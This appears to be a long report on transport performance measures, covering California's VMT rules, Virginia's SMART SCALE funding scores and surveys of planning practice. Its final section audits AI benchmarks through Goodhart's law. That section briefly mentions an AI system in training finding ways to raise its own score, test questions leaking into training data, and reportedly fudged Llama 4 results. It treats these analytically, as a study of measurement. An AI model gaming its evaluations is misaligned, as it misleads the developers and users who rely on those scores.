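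Even if the law did cause a shift, it would be a shift in where cities allow homes. Finding out whether people drive less requires measuring their driving afterwards, and Volker, Hosseinzade and Handy found that most jurisdictions paid little attention to this. Access has probably improved for people who moved into the low-VMT areas, since these tend to be close to destinations, but the studies measured driving and location, not access.

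Hosseinzade also surveyed 133 cities and counties to find out why some adopted VMT thresholds. Local political ideology and the agency's commitment to environmental goals were both significant predictors. The odds of adoption were more than 30 times higher where the planning staff included environmental advocates. If half of the places without advocates had adopted a threshold, that would mean about 97% of the places with them did. The size of this effect should not be taken literally, because a city that already likes the policy will also attract and hire such people. The finding fits the English experience, where good work often depended on one committed officer.

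Jurisdictions where people already drove less tended to adopt stricter thresholds. They may care more about the environment, but a strict threshold is also easier for them to adopt because more of their projects already meet it. A state that lets local governments choose their own thresholds can therefore end up with the strictest ones where they are least needed.

### Different tools, different maps

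An engineer can check a delay forecast by standing at a junction with a stopwatch, but it is much harder to check a forecast of how much people will drive when they live in a block of flats that hasn't been built. Cities estimate this with models, and different models identify different neighbourhoods as having low vehicle miles travelled (VMT).

In 2025 Rachel Strangeway and Zack Subin of the Terner Center, a housing research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, compared three models that estimate vehicle miles travelled (VMT) per person. *How California makes it harder to build homes where people drive less*, a summary by the pro-housing campaign group California YIMBY, describes the models' data sources. The state's model uses data that regional agencies collected before the pandemic. Replica simulates travel from anonymised mobile-phone data for 2023, and LATCH is based on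 a 2017 national household survey. For each model, Strangeway and Subin marked the areas where VMT per person was at least 15% below average.

By Replica's estimate, 62% of Los Angeles residents live in low-VMT areas, compared with 40% by the state's model. More than a fifth of the city's residents live in places whose status depends on which model is used, and that status can determine whether new homes there qualify for faster approval. Strangeway and Subin also checked the models against traffic data, and Davis Vanguard's *California's VMT Problem* reports that they found the state's model the least accurate. Some of the gap may reflect changes in travel since the pandemic. That would mean the state's figures are out of date, which is easier to fix than a bad model.

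Whether a neighbourhood passes also depends on which average is used. Suppose that people drive 16 miles a day in one region and 20 statewide. A neighbourhood where they drive 15 miles fails against the regional threshold of 13.6 miles but passes against the statewide one of 17. Bay Area residents drive less than most Californians, and Strangeway and Subin found that a statewide average would make 40% more of the area's neighbourhoods eligible. California YIMBY supports this change, which would also allow more building.

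A statewide average is better if the aim is to put homes where people drive least, but it would not help rural counties, where nearly every site already fails. A regional average shows whether a site is good by the standards of its area. The experts who argued over connectivity scores in Hertfordshire also disagreed about which places to compare.

Researchers at the Mineta Transportation Institute in San Jose similarly found significant differences in consistency and data accuracy among the tools in general, according to METRO Magazine's *Mineta Report Analyzes VMT Tools for California's Climate Goals* (2025). With so little monitoring of finished buildings, cities have few chances to learn which tool was right.

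In 2025, an appeal court added to the uncertainty by rejecting thresholds that San Diego County had used to screen infill and small projects out of detailed analysis. Coblentz's *CEQA Transportation Mitigation Fees and Other Key Reforms*, a law firm's guide, explains that the court wanted evidence about the location, while the thresholds rested on general assumptions. The court accepted that SB 743 was meant to encourage infill but held that infill does not automatically have a small effect on driving. That seems factually right, but it makes screening more expensive, and the low cost of screening was much of the attraction for builders in cities.

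Electric cars weaken California's reason for choosing VMT. In Streetsblog SF's *Op/Ed: Why Affordable Housing Doesn't Offset Vehicle Miles Traveled* (2026), the environmental planner Sean Noonan questions whether VMT is still a reliable proxy for exhaust emissions as zero-emission vehicles spread. Unlike in Goodhart's law, a change in technology can weaken the link between a proxy and its goal without anyone manipulating the measure. Electric cars still take up road space and cause crashes, so VMT would still measure some harms, but not the ones that led the state to choose it.

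### Paying for miles

If a project fails the vehicle miles traveled (VMT) test, its developer has to reduce the driving it is forecast to generate, which is difficult for a single housing development far from a bus route. Several planners told Barbour and colleagues that measures to reduce driving in rural and suburban places are expensive, ineffective or both. Some cities therefore let developers pay for improvements elsewhere.

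In 2020, San Diego divided the city into four zones. Developers in the zone with the most driving pay $1,400 per vehicle mile, and the city spends the money on walking, cycling and other measures in the three zones where people drive less. At least half of the money must go to disadvantaged neighbourhoods. The city argues that a dollar spent in a dense area reduces driving more than one spent at the city's edge, which is probably true. But the payment doesn't shorten the drives of people in the new outlying houses or let them reach more places. Under an access standard that applied to each new home, it would not count as a remedy.

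Payments also make forecast errors expensive. If a city charged $1,400 for each daily mile above the threshold, the 200 people at the edge of town in the earlier example would generate a bill of about $2.5 million. If another tool estimated their driving at 23.4 miles a day each, or 10% lower, the excess would fall from 1,800 miles to 1,280 and the bill would fall by 29%, so a developer would have good reason to argue for that tool.

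Assembly Bill 130 (AB 130), a 2025 budget law, created a statewide version. If the agency in charge agrees, a developer can address a project's VMT impact by paying into a state fund for affordable housing and related infrastructure in places where people drive less. According to Coblentz, the law did not specify the fee or whether paying it would fully settle a project's obligation. It left both questions to the state's planning office, along with how to estimate the driving each payment would prevent, and required the first guidance by 1 July 2026.

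That estimate is the weak point. Noonan objects that the standard formula for affordable housing applies nationwide averages to places that differ, and that agencies rarely check VMT after a project is finished. The payment also prevents no driving if the fund helps to build flats that would have gone up anyway. Those flats may still be worth building, because their residents gain homes close to jobs and shops. California would then be improving access while justifying the payment by an uncertain reduction in miles driven.

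AB 130 and a companion law, SB 131, also exempted much infill housing from the Act. The UC Davis Institute of Transportation Studies calls the two laws one of the most significant expansions of exemptions in the past decade. An exempt project needs no VMT study under the Act, so the metric now matters less for the city housing it was supposed to help. Any rise in infill after 2025 will also be even harder to attribute to SB 743.

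### Highways

Widening a congested highway used to look good for the environment under the Act because it reduced delay, but under VMT it can count as a significant harm. Duranton and Turner estimate that driving on interstates rises about as fast as lane space, which implies that the harm is large. The switch should therefore have affected road building at least as much as housing.

There is some evidence that California's switch to vehicle miles traveled (VMT) has hindered road projects. Noonan (2026), in *Op/Ed: CEQA Reform Bill Will Get Final Assembly Hearing on Wednesday*, writes that the VMT system is "broadly stalling" road widening, toll lanes and other projects across the state. The Orange County Business Council (2026), which wants limits on the rules, says that unpredictable and excessive mitigation requirements can delay transport projects and raise their costs. The claim is more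 credible because the two agree on it despite wanting different outcomes. But Noonan gives no count of stalled projects, and highway projects also stall for lack of money. An agency can also approve a project with a significant impact by formally declaring that mitigation is infeasible, so the VMT rules can delay a highway and raise its cost without stopping it.

People also dispute whether SB 743 was supposed to apply to roads. Supporters of looser rules say the legislature meant it to encourage infill, not to constrain essential infrastructure. Noonan finds the text unclear, but presumes that lawmakers would have explicitly exempted transport projects if they had wanted to.

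Rural areas won an exemption in 2026. Their agencies argued that people there have to drive long distances, that buses are scarce and that many road projects are for evacuation or safety. Assembly Bill 2059 (AB 2059) changed considerably on its way through the legislature:

- In March it would have limited the cost of VMT remedies to 5% of a transport project's total cost in counties with fewer than 200,000 people, according to the Assembly Committee on Natural Resources' *AB 2059* (2026).
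- By late April the limit had gone. The California Legislature (2026) describes a new rule that presumed a project's VMT impact to be insignificant if at least 80% of it lay in nonmetropolitan counties. Projects that added ordinary lanes to state highways had to show a safety or evacuation need.
- The final version became law on 27 September. As CalMatters summarises it, the presumption applies if at least 70% of the project lies in such counties and the agency announces its environmental report by the end of 2031. Caltrans must publish guidance on rural VMT remedies by the end of 2030.

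Noonan counted 22 of California's 58 counties as nonmetropolitan under the spring version. He expected the bill to allow roads that existing rules would have prevented, which would spread out development. Several environmental groups nevertheless moved from opposition to neutrality after the April changes. The Orange County Business Council withdrew its support because the bill no longer helped the rest of the state.

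A second law of September 2026, Senate Bill 1087 (SB 1087), requires Caltrans to measure its highway projects against regional climate plans, according to Newton's *Newsom Signs Bill to Better Align California Transportation Spending With Climate Goals* (2026). It also extends the regions' emissions targets to 2045 and has them prepare new plans every eight years instead of four, with a progress report in between. The standard is emissions from cars and light lorries, which still does not measure access. The law does not specify how much a poor match with a regional plan will count against a highway project. Brookings' *California's road to climate progress* made a related criticism of the older laws, including SB 743, arguing that the state provides too little money to carry out its plans and has too little authority to enforce them.

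### Proposition 45 and the study still to come

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 45, which would have sped up environmental review for "essential" projects such as housing, water, broadband and transit. Agencies would have had 365 business days to finish an environmental impact report, and courts 270 days to resolve a lawsuit. Reyes-Velarde (2026) reported in *Californians vote to keep environmental protections, even with the red tape* that the measure had lost by 55.7% to 44.3% with about 76% of votes counted.

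The result did not change transport review. Proposition 45 dealt with deadlines, procedure and the powers of courts, and the Legislative Analyst's Office describes no change to the VMT metric. Its one indirect effect would have been to make agencies judge each eligible project by the standards in force when the developer applied, so later changes to VMT rules would not have applied to projects already under review.

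Campaigners disagreed about which transport projects Proposition 45 would have helped. The Center for Biological Diversity's *California Voters Reject Polluters-Backed Proposition 45* (2026) lists freeway expansions among the projects that could have avoided a thorough review. Defazio-Farrell, a land-use lawyer who supported the measure, thought it would speed up new rail lines in San Diego (*Op/Ed: Prop 45 Isn't Just a Highway Measure*, 2026). Streets For All, a campaign group, opposed it partly on the grounds that it left out train stations and many cycling and walking projects.

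The state may examine the metric. CARB's *Senate Bill 768* (2024), a summary by California's air-quality regulator, describes a law that requires the state housing department to study, by 1 January 2028, how vehicle miles traveled (VMT) is used in reviewing housing. The study must cover how agencies have applied the VMT guidance, the results, and which remedies are available in rural, suburban and urban areas. It will go ahead only if the legislature funds it, and because it concerns housing, it is unlikely to show how the switch has affected highways.

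## Surveys of planning practice and Virginia's funding scores

In England and California, a government told many authorities at once to change what they measured. Most other agencies could choose their own measures, and researchers have studied those choices by reading transport plans and questioning planners. Virginia is also a useful case because it includes access in the formula it uses to allocate transport money, and it publishes the scores.

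### Goals without measures

Boisjoly and El-Geneidy (2017), in *How to get there?*, read the long-range transport plans of 32 metropolitan areas: 18 in the United States, eight in Europe, three in Canada, two in Australia, and Singapore. They chose areas that were in high-income countries, had more than 2.5 million people (2 million in Europe), and had a plan in English or French. They noted each plan's goals and performance indicators, then searched for words such as "access" and "reach" to catch anything they had missed. They classed average commuting time as a measure of mobility, since a shorter trip does not necessarily put more places within reach.

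Their table lists an access-related vision, goal or objective for 21 of the 32 plans, though some are as vague as Houston's "increased safety, access and mobility". About seven plans used access to compare projects or scenarios, not counting separate equity reviews. Only three of these, for Baltimore, Seattle and Vancouver, applied it to individual projects. The Seattle and Vancouver plans stated no access goal, so a plan's goals seem to be a poor guide to how an agency chooses what to build.

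Some of these uses were also weak. In Seattle, a project could earn two points for serving an area with more than 15 jobs per acre, even if it made those jobs no easier to reach. London calculated how many more jobs people could reach within 45 minutes by public transport, but its plan stated no weight for the result and left it out of the final table comparing scenarios.

Other agencies had an access goal but measured something else. The plan for Minneapolis and St Paul tracked its "Access to Destinations" goal by hours of delay per person, public transport ridership and miles of special lanes. The agency could have reported better access just because traffic was moving faster. This is a failure of construct validity, and anyone who counted only access goals would miss it. Researchers had published a detailed study of access in the same region in 2010, but Boisjoly and El-Geneidy found no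 sign that the plan used it.

Many American agencies calculated access properly, but only for federally required equity reviews, which compare poor or minority residents with everyone else. These agencies had the data and software to measure access but still chose projects by other means.

Proffitt, Bartholomew and colleagues (2017), in *Accessibility planning in American metropolitan areas*, reached a similar conclusion after using an index to score how far each plan in a nationally representative sample of 42 regional plans used ideas about access. Most plans had access goals, but few defined access or measured it, and in most, vehicle speed remained the basic test of success. Large, rich regions were the most likely to focus on access, which Proffitt and colleagues attribute to these regions' greater planning capacity. That is plausible, but large regions also tend to have more public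 transport and worse congestion, which gives their planners other reasons to consider more than speed.

### What planners say stops them

Boisjoly (2018), in *Towards a better implementation of accessibility indicators in land use and transport*, reports a survey of 343 practitioners. Most knew about access but did not consider it in their work, and the two main barriers were lack of knowledge and lack of data. Organisations that used access indicators did so mainly because planning documents included clear indicators and planners took the initiative. Brookings' *Measuring performance* reports that most practitioners who do not use access metrics still think such metrics can and should influence decisions. Few planners seem to oppose using access metrics in principle, though people who answer a survey about access are probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

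Siddiq and Taylor (2021), in *Tools of the Trade?*, reviewed 54 access measures and interviewed five practitioners who were among the first to use them. The interviewees named three main obstacles:

- There is no standard measure that everyone accepts.
- The results are hard to interpret and explain.
- Institutions resist giving up established traffic measures for ones that are easier to contest.

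Most also complained that the tools were complex and opaque (one called them "black boxes") and that they lacked the in-house expertise to use them well. Five early adopters cannot represent the profession, but they wanted access measures to work, so their complaints are hard to dismiss as excuses.

The review supports some of these complaints. Only five of the 54 measures were tools planners could readily use. About a third covered only jobs, 30% covered only driving, and few were meant for judging a single project. Siddiq and Taylor thought none was clearly the best. Simple measures leave out important factors such as whether people have a car, while fuller ones are harder to explain to elected officials.

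Boisjoly's work suggests that simple measures are often good enough. She compared three measures of access to jobs by public transport in the Toronto region and judged the simplest, the number of jobs within 45 minutes at 8 a.m., the most suitable for regional planning. A large agency can manage a more complex measure. By late 2020, the San Francisco Bay Area's transport commission was using a logsum to help rank projects, according to Siddiq and Taylor. Its 2013 plan had measured access to jobs by average commuting time.

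Better software has made access easier to calculate but has not removed the other obstacles, as England's experience with free mapping software showed. Siddiq and Taylor found that the tools could already do much more than planners used them for, and that agencies mostly added access to their traffic measures without replacing any. *A transportation paradigm shift that we need is moving too slowly* (2024), from the State Smart Transportation Initiative (SSTI), warns that without a coordinated national movement, measuring access will remain "an ad hoc process" and a low priority. SSTI promotes access measures and was recruiting agencies for a pilot at the time, so it had little reason to understate their progress.

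Siddiq and Taylor are more patient, noting that a newer kind of travel forecasting model took about 25 years to come into wide use. But those models did the same job as the ones they replaced. Access is probably harder for an agency to accept because it changes what counts as a good project.

A legal duty might help more than another tool. American federal law lists access as a goal without defining it clearly, and Proffitt and colleagues recommend changing the federal guidelines. But a duty may change only the decisions it covers. In California, most of the localities surveyed kept delay as a measure in their other permit rules.

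### The case for keeping delay

Engineers may have good reason for some of what reformers call habit. They rely on LOS to size projects, as Ohio's transport department has said, and they cannot use a count of reachable jobs to work out how many lanes a road needs.

Siddiq and Taylor favour access, but they accept that traffic measures generally capture what they are meant to measure more completely than access measures do. LOS can describe cars passing through a junction reasonably well, whereas a person's access to groceries depends on much more than a quick trip to the nearest shop. A familiar measure is also easier to defend when an agency has to justify a refusal or a bill for road works to a developer.

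An agency can still pick a road for its effect on access and then use delay to decide the road's size. It can also consider both access and delay when choosing which road to build, as Virginia does.

### How Virginia scores a project

Virginia passed a law in 2014 that requires its Commonwealth Transportation Board to score transport projects before funding them. The board's *SMART SCALE Technical Guide* (2025) describes the earlier process as "politically driven and opaque". Under the new process, SMART SCALE, local governments, regional bodies and transit agencies submit projects every two years. The state had allocated nearly $7 billion this way by the fifth round, according to Henrico Citizen's *Virginia to conduct in depth review of SMART SCALE process*. The system covers two grant programmes, which together receive 40% of what remains in the state's main funding formula after some specialised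 programmes receive their share.

The weights depend on the area:

| Factor | A: Northern Virginia and Hampton Roads | B: areas such as Richmond | C: areas such as Harrisonburg | D: mostly rural areas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 15% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Congestion | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Access | 25% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Economic development | 5% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Environment | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

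Congestion still has the largest weight in the most crowded areas, but Virginia counts people instead of vehicles. Half of the congestion factor is the increase in the number of people a route can carry at peak times, and the other half is the reduction in the total hours people are delayed. A full bus therefore counts for far more than a car carrying one person, unlike in an LOS grade.

The access factor has three parts. The change in the number of jobs people can reach makes up 60%. The same change for residents who are poor, belong to a minority or speak limited English makes up 20%. The remaining 20% comes from a checklist score for features such as bus improvements and cycle lanes, multiplied by the number of extra peak-time travellers who would not be driving alone. Staff count jobs within 45 minutes by car or 60 minutes by other modes, and give nearer jobs more weight.

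Staff calculate access to jobs with and without the project by changing the speeds or the quality of the service. They assume that no homes or jobs move in response to the new road, so Levine's objection to assuming fixed land use applies.

Land use is a separate multiplier that can at most double a project's points. It is also based on access, but to destinations other than work. According to SMART SCALE's guide to its scorecards, staff scale this access by the density of people and jobs expected around the project in 2040 and by the growth in density since 2010.

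The Board's technical guide gives a worked example for a type A area. Each factor value is a percentage of the best result in the state, averaged over the measures in that factor.

| Factor | Value out of 100 | Weight | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 4.1 | 15% | 0.62 |
| Congestion | 1.1 | 45% | 0.50 |
| Access | 0.2 | 25% | 0.05 |
| Economic development | 2.6 | 5% | 0.13 |
| Environment | 0.3 | 10% | 0.03 |
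| Total | | | 1.33 |

The project's land use value is 73.2, so staff multiply the total by 1.732 to get 2.30. They then divide this by the money requested from the two programmes, in tens of millions of dollars. The project costs $20 million, but its sponsor asks for $12.4 million, so the final score is 2.30 ÷ 1.24, or 1.85.

Access has a weight of 25% but supplies less than 4% of the points before the multiplier. If the project's access value doubled to 0.4, its score would rise from 1.85 to 1.93. The sponsor could get the same increase by finding another $500,000 elsewhere and asking the state for $11.9 million. The Board wants sponsors to bring in outside money, but this rule lets a richer county raise a project's score without changing what the project does for travellers.

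Access contributes little because of the way staff scale the values. If one huge project improves access far more than any other, it scores 100 and the rest may all score close to zero, whatever weight access has. A bridge and road-widening scheme on Interstate 64 scored 24.3 for congestion in the first round and 100 in the second, mainly because a larger project had dropped out. An AI developer that combined a measure of users' success with ordinary test scores would need to check for the same problem, because a measure with a large official weight may still have little influence on the ranking.

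### Did access change what Virginia funded?

In *A Statistical Analysis of the Virginia Smart Scale Scoring Methodology*, Garcia and Srivastava (2018) recalculated the scores of 404 projects with more weight on access to see whether those around Fredericksburg would rank higher. They found only small improvements. However, their code mistakenly gives safety and economic development a weight of 50% each in type A areas, when the correct figure was 5%, so the result is unreliable for those areas. The finding that access had little influence does fit the worked example.

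The best evidence comes from land use, because the Commonwealth Transportation Board's staff re-scored real applications under different rules. Until 2023, staff added land-use points to those for the other factors. The Board's *SMART SCALE Process Review Update* (September 2023) reported that land use was supplying a majority of project benefits. Staff proposed making it a multiplier instead and tested the change on all 394 scored applications from the fifth round.

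An invented example shows why this matters for small projects. Suppose a new pavement near some shops has a land use value of 20, weighted at 10%, and earns 0.05 points for everything else. The old method adds 2 points for land use to the 0.05, giving 2.05. Multiplying the 0.05 by 1.2 instead gives 0.06. Because the pavement is cheap, dividing 2.05 points by its cost would have given it a high score.

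In the Lynchburg district, the multiplier would have removed three of the 12 funded projects and added two. A $2.5 million set of pedestrian improvements in the town of Halifax would have fallen 259 places and lost its funding. The two added projects were a $10.7 million package of highway safety improvements and a $19 million roundabout. The Commonwealth Transportation Board's *SMART SCALE Process Review Update* (December 2023) reports a similar pattern across the state, where the change mostly removed small walking and cycling projects and added larger highway projects. The test also moved the weight previously given to land use to other factors, which may explain part of the difference.

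Staff combined the multiplier with other changes, including a rule reserving one programme for larger kinds of project. In the September test, the full package would have dropped 68 of the 152 funded projects and added 29. Walking and cycling projects would have fallen from 48 to 13.

The formula clearly affects what gets built, but the land use factor was a questionable measure of a project's own benefits. Projects scored higher for being in places with good access, whether or not they improved that access. Staff fairly objected to this, wanting to emphasise "what the project's benefits are versus where the project is located". They could have addressed this by measuring more carefully how much a new pavement helps people reach shops on foot, a benefit the main access factor largely misses because it counts only jobs.

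### How the weights changed

In *CSG comments* (2023), the Coalition for Smarter Growth, which supports compact development, asked the Commonwealth Transportation Board to keep the land use factor or at least give access a heavy weight. In December 2023 the Board rejected the staff's multiplier and removed land use completely. Under the *Revised SMART SCALE Policy as Acted upon by the Board* (2023), access gained weight only in type A and B areas, by 10 and 5 percentage points respectively. The rest of the old land use weight went to safety in type A, congestion in type B, safety and congestion in type C, and safety in type D.

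The removal lasted about a month. *Va. transportation board reverses vote on considering land use in funding decisions* (Cline, 2024) reports that the governor's administration and consultants questioned whether the removal was legal. The 2014 law lists land use among the factors for areas with more than 200,000 people. The Board then adopted the multiplier after all and kept the other new weights.

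| Area type | 2017 rules | Fifth round | Since January 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | access 15%, land use 20% | access 15%, land use 20% | access 25%, land use multiplier |
| B | access 25%, land use 10% | access 20%, land use 15% | access 25%, land use multiplier |
| C | access 25% | access 15%, land use 10% | access 15%, land use multiplier |
| D | access 15% | access 10%, land use 10% | access 10%, land use multiplier |

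Access now has more weight than it did in 2017 in the most crowded areas, but less in small cities and rural areas. An area's weighting can also change when it is reclassified. TJPDC's *SMART SCALE Area Type Change Approved* reports that the rural localities around Charlottesville have moved from type C to type D, which cuts their access weight from 15% to 10% and gives safety more weight.

The dispute was partly about which region should get the money. According to Cline, the concern was that density gave Northern Virginia too much of an advantage, although the staff's review had found no bias towards urban projects. The law kept land use in the formula when the Board wanted to remove it, which supports the view that a legal duty matters. But the law let the Board set the weights, and the Board could greatly reduce the factor's influence on small projects without removing it.

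The Board can also depart from the rankings if a majority agrees, though the published scores make such departures visible. In the fifth round, it took $6.7 million from a road project in Amherst County and funded two turning-lane projects instead.

Studies of plans can establish what agencies adopted, and surveys can establish what reasons planners give. Virginia's tests add evidence about which projects win. None of this research tracked whether residents could reach more jobs or shops afterwards. Virginia's rankings would allow a reasonable test of whether the projects helped. Researchers could compare places whose projects narrowly won funding with places whose projects narrowly missed it, measuring people's access several years later. To find out how much of the benefit came from measuring access, they would also need to re-score each round without the access factor and see which projects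 would have won instead.

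## Audits of what AI benchmarks and usage counts measure

Level of service (LOS) measures traffic delay at a junction fairly well. Reformers object to it mainly because delay is the wrong basis for judging a new building. Popular measures of AI systems are open to the same objection and to a more basic one, that a test of "reasoning" or "bias" may not measure reasoning or bias at all.

Five measures play roughly the part in AI that vehicle flow plays in transport:

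| Measure | What it counts | Why it is easy to count | What it stands in for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark accuracy | Right answers to a fixed set of questions | A program compares each answer with a key | Ability to help with users' own questions |
| Tasks closed | Jobs marked as finished, or that pass an automatic check | Software keeps the tally | Work that somebody needed, done properly |
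| Tokens consumed | Small pieces of text that a model reads or writes | Suppliers already count them for billing | Useful work done with AI |
| Time spent | Minutes that people use a product | The product logs them | How much people get out of it |
| Approval clicks | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Each takes the user a second | Whether the answer helped |

Approval clicks, time spent and token counts can all be collected without finding out whether the user got what they wanted. Approval clicks come closest because they come from the user, but people usually click before they know how the advice turned out. Time spent is ambiguous, as a small travel area is, because a long session could mean that someone is getting a lot done or that they are stuck. Token counts, like vehicle miles, measure activity, and a better system might need fewer tokens to get the same result.

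### Four ways for a measure to fail

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can cause this.

They call the simplest one regressional. A measure equals the goal plus some error:

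Measure = goal + error

Anyone who picks the highest score is therefore partly selecting for lucky errors. If the goal and the error vary independently and equally widely, an option that scores 2 points above average will typically be only 1 point better in reality. Virginia funds the transport projects with the highest forecast benefits for the money, so the winners probably deliver somewhat less than forecast, even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of an AI tax assistant on 500 questions, and every version has the same 80% chance of answering any question correctly. The best of the 20 would typically score about 83%, and the company would think it had found an improvement. A longer test would shrink this error but not remove it.

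In the extremal mechanism, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not far outside it. Within a town, less delay at junctions generally makes trips easier. But delay is lowest on empty country roads, like those Levine's remote site near Ann Arbor would probably have, where residents could reach few jobs. Similarly, suppose an AI benchmark's answer key is wrong on 3% of questions. Accuracy rises with ability until a model reaches about 97%, and after that a model can gain points only by matching the key's mistakes.

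Causal failures happen when acting on the measure changes what it depends on. Manheim and Garrabrant mention that enough windmills in one place can slow the wind. Induced travel is similar, because the lanes an agency adds to cut delay attract more cars. In AI, models that know more tend to do better on a test, until the test questions get into the training data and a model can answer from memory. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), OpenAI has published evidence that this happened to leading models on SWE-Bench, a widely used coding benchmark.

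The adversarial mechanism needs a second party with different aims. LOS inputs are easy to adjust, as Oregon's transport department complained, so a developer's consultant has an obvious opportunity to manipulate them. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. An AI system in training can also be the second party if it finds ways to raise its own score.

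Manheim and Garrabrant note that the harm grows with the effort put into raising the proxy, so a score that software optimizes directly is especially at risk.

### What benchmark designers check

Goodhart's law describes a measure that once tracked its goal, but a benchmark may never have measured what it was meant to, in which case it lacks construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for evidence of construct validity in papers that introduced benchmarks for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

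The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, none published after 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 of these and answered 21 questions about each.

| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
| --- | --- |
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
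| Compared results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, such as that of "harmlessness", which people understand in many ways. Because few papers used statistical tests, readers of most papers could not tell a real improvement from a lucky score like the 83% in the tax example.

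Many designers also used whatever questions were available. This was the only way of choosing questions for 12.3% of benchmarks and one of several for another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues explain the risk with AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

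The audit has a similar design to Boisjoly and El-Geneidy's reading of 32 transport plans, and a similar limitation. A benchmark can be valid even if its paper contains no evidence of this, just as a planner may consider access without writing it down. The coding also required judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between the percentages mean little. Still, fewer than a third of the papers compared the test with anything more realistic, which is a poor result for the field.

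Newer benchmarks often test agents, meaning AI systems that use software tools to complete whole tasks. The check that decides whether a task is complete can be wrong, even though counting completed tasks seems closer to what users want than counting right answers. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an examination of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven of them. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks, presumably because the right outcome was to leave the booking unchanged, for instance when the customer was not entitled to a change. Similarly, a junction on an empty road gets an A for traffic flow even though nobody is using it.

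Many agent benchmarks also use a second language model to play the customer. Caban cites an experiment that compared these simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Swapping one simulated customer for another changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

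Caban argues that such errors multiply. If a test keeps 70% of its validity when designers write the tasks, 80% when software simulates the customer and 75% when a program marks the result, it keeps no more than 42% overall. These percentages are illustrative, and multiplying them assumes that the three losses are independent. But Caban is right that careful marking cannot make up for bad tasks.

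### Whether tests of the same thing agree

Researchers can also check a test against other tests. Two measures of reasoning should rank AI models in a similar order, and each should agree less with a measure of something else. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks, which they sorted into 11 concepts. Four were capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven concerned safety, such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests.

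Desai and colleagues ran 53 models and calculated the correlation between the model rankings from each pair of benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 means that the orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the better models from the average and four whose results depended on how models formatted their answers, which left 48 benchmarks.

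Scores on capability benchmarks mostly correlated with each other, and scores on reasoning tests correlated about as strongly with scores on knowledge tests as with scores on other reasoning tests. A developer who reports high scores on both a reasoning test and a knowledge test may therefore be reporting nearly the same result twice.

Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they tested the same concept. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative, so a model that looked safe on one test could look unsafe on another. Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof that the tests are bad, because "bias" may cover several things that need not be correlated. Access scores have the same problem, since which of two homes ranks higher can depend on the travel time limit. In both fields, readers need to know which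 measure was chosen to interpret a word such as "safe" or "accessible".

How closely two tests agreed also depended on their format, sometimes more than on the concept they were meant to measure. Desai and colleagues compared multiple-choice tests, tests that require an exact answer and tests in which a language model marks free text. In a regression, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). One multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with other tests of refusal.

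Their clearest case is BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias. One question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model might choose the man because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (margin of error 0.07 to 0.23).

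General ability probably affects results on many tests, and Desai and colleagues did not remove its influence, so the correlation alone would be weak evidence. The form of the questions is separate evidence for the finding. The method also does not reclassify every benchmark, since one for over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) clearly fitted its own label best.

BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. A company could therefore improve its reported bias score by making its models better at reasoning, without doing anything about bias. LOS does not have this defect, because a planner who reads a grade of D at least knows that it refers to delay.

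### Who chooses the tests

Better statistics would not settle which abilities deserve a test. Branford and Kraft argue that a few elite, mostly Western institutions create the most influential benchmarks, which everyone else then has to compete on. High scores bring customers, citations and trust. Training data costs money, so developers have little reason to collect data that would not raise a score, such as facts about places the tests rarely mention. Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which over-represented men and Western locations. Models then improve most for the people whose questions the test designers had in mind.

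Branford and Kraft call this a structural injustice, a term from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, because it can arise without anyone behaving badly. They also describe a more ordinary conflict of interest. OpenAI paid to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and advertised its o3 model partly on its score there. The funding was secret until o3's release, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This gave outsiders good reason to want the o3 score checked, though it does not show that the score was wrong.

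Anyone can publish a benchmark, but Branford and Kraft argue that very few become standards and that researchers who ignore the standards find it hard to get noticed. The history of LOS supports them. A committee of highway engineers designed the LOS grade with drivers in mind, and decades later it still ignores how many people each vehicle carries. The public has some control over such choices in transport. State law, for example, helped restore land use to Virginia's formula, but no comparable body decides which AI benchmarks become standards.

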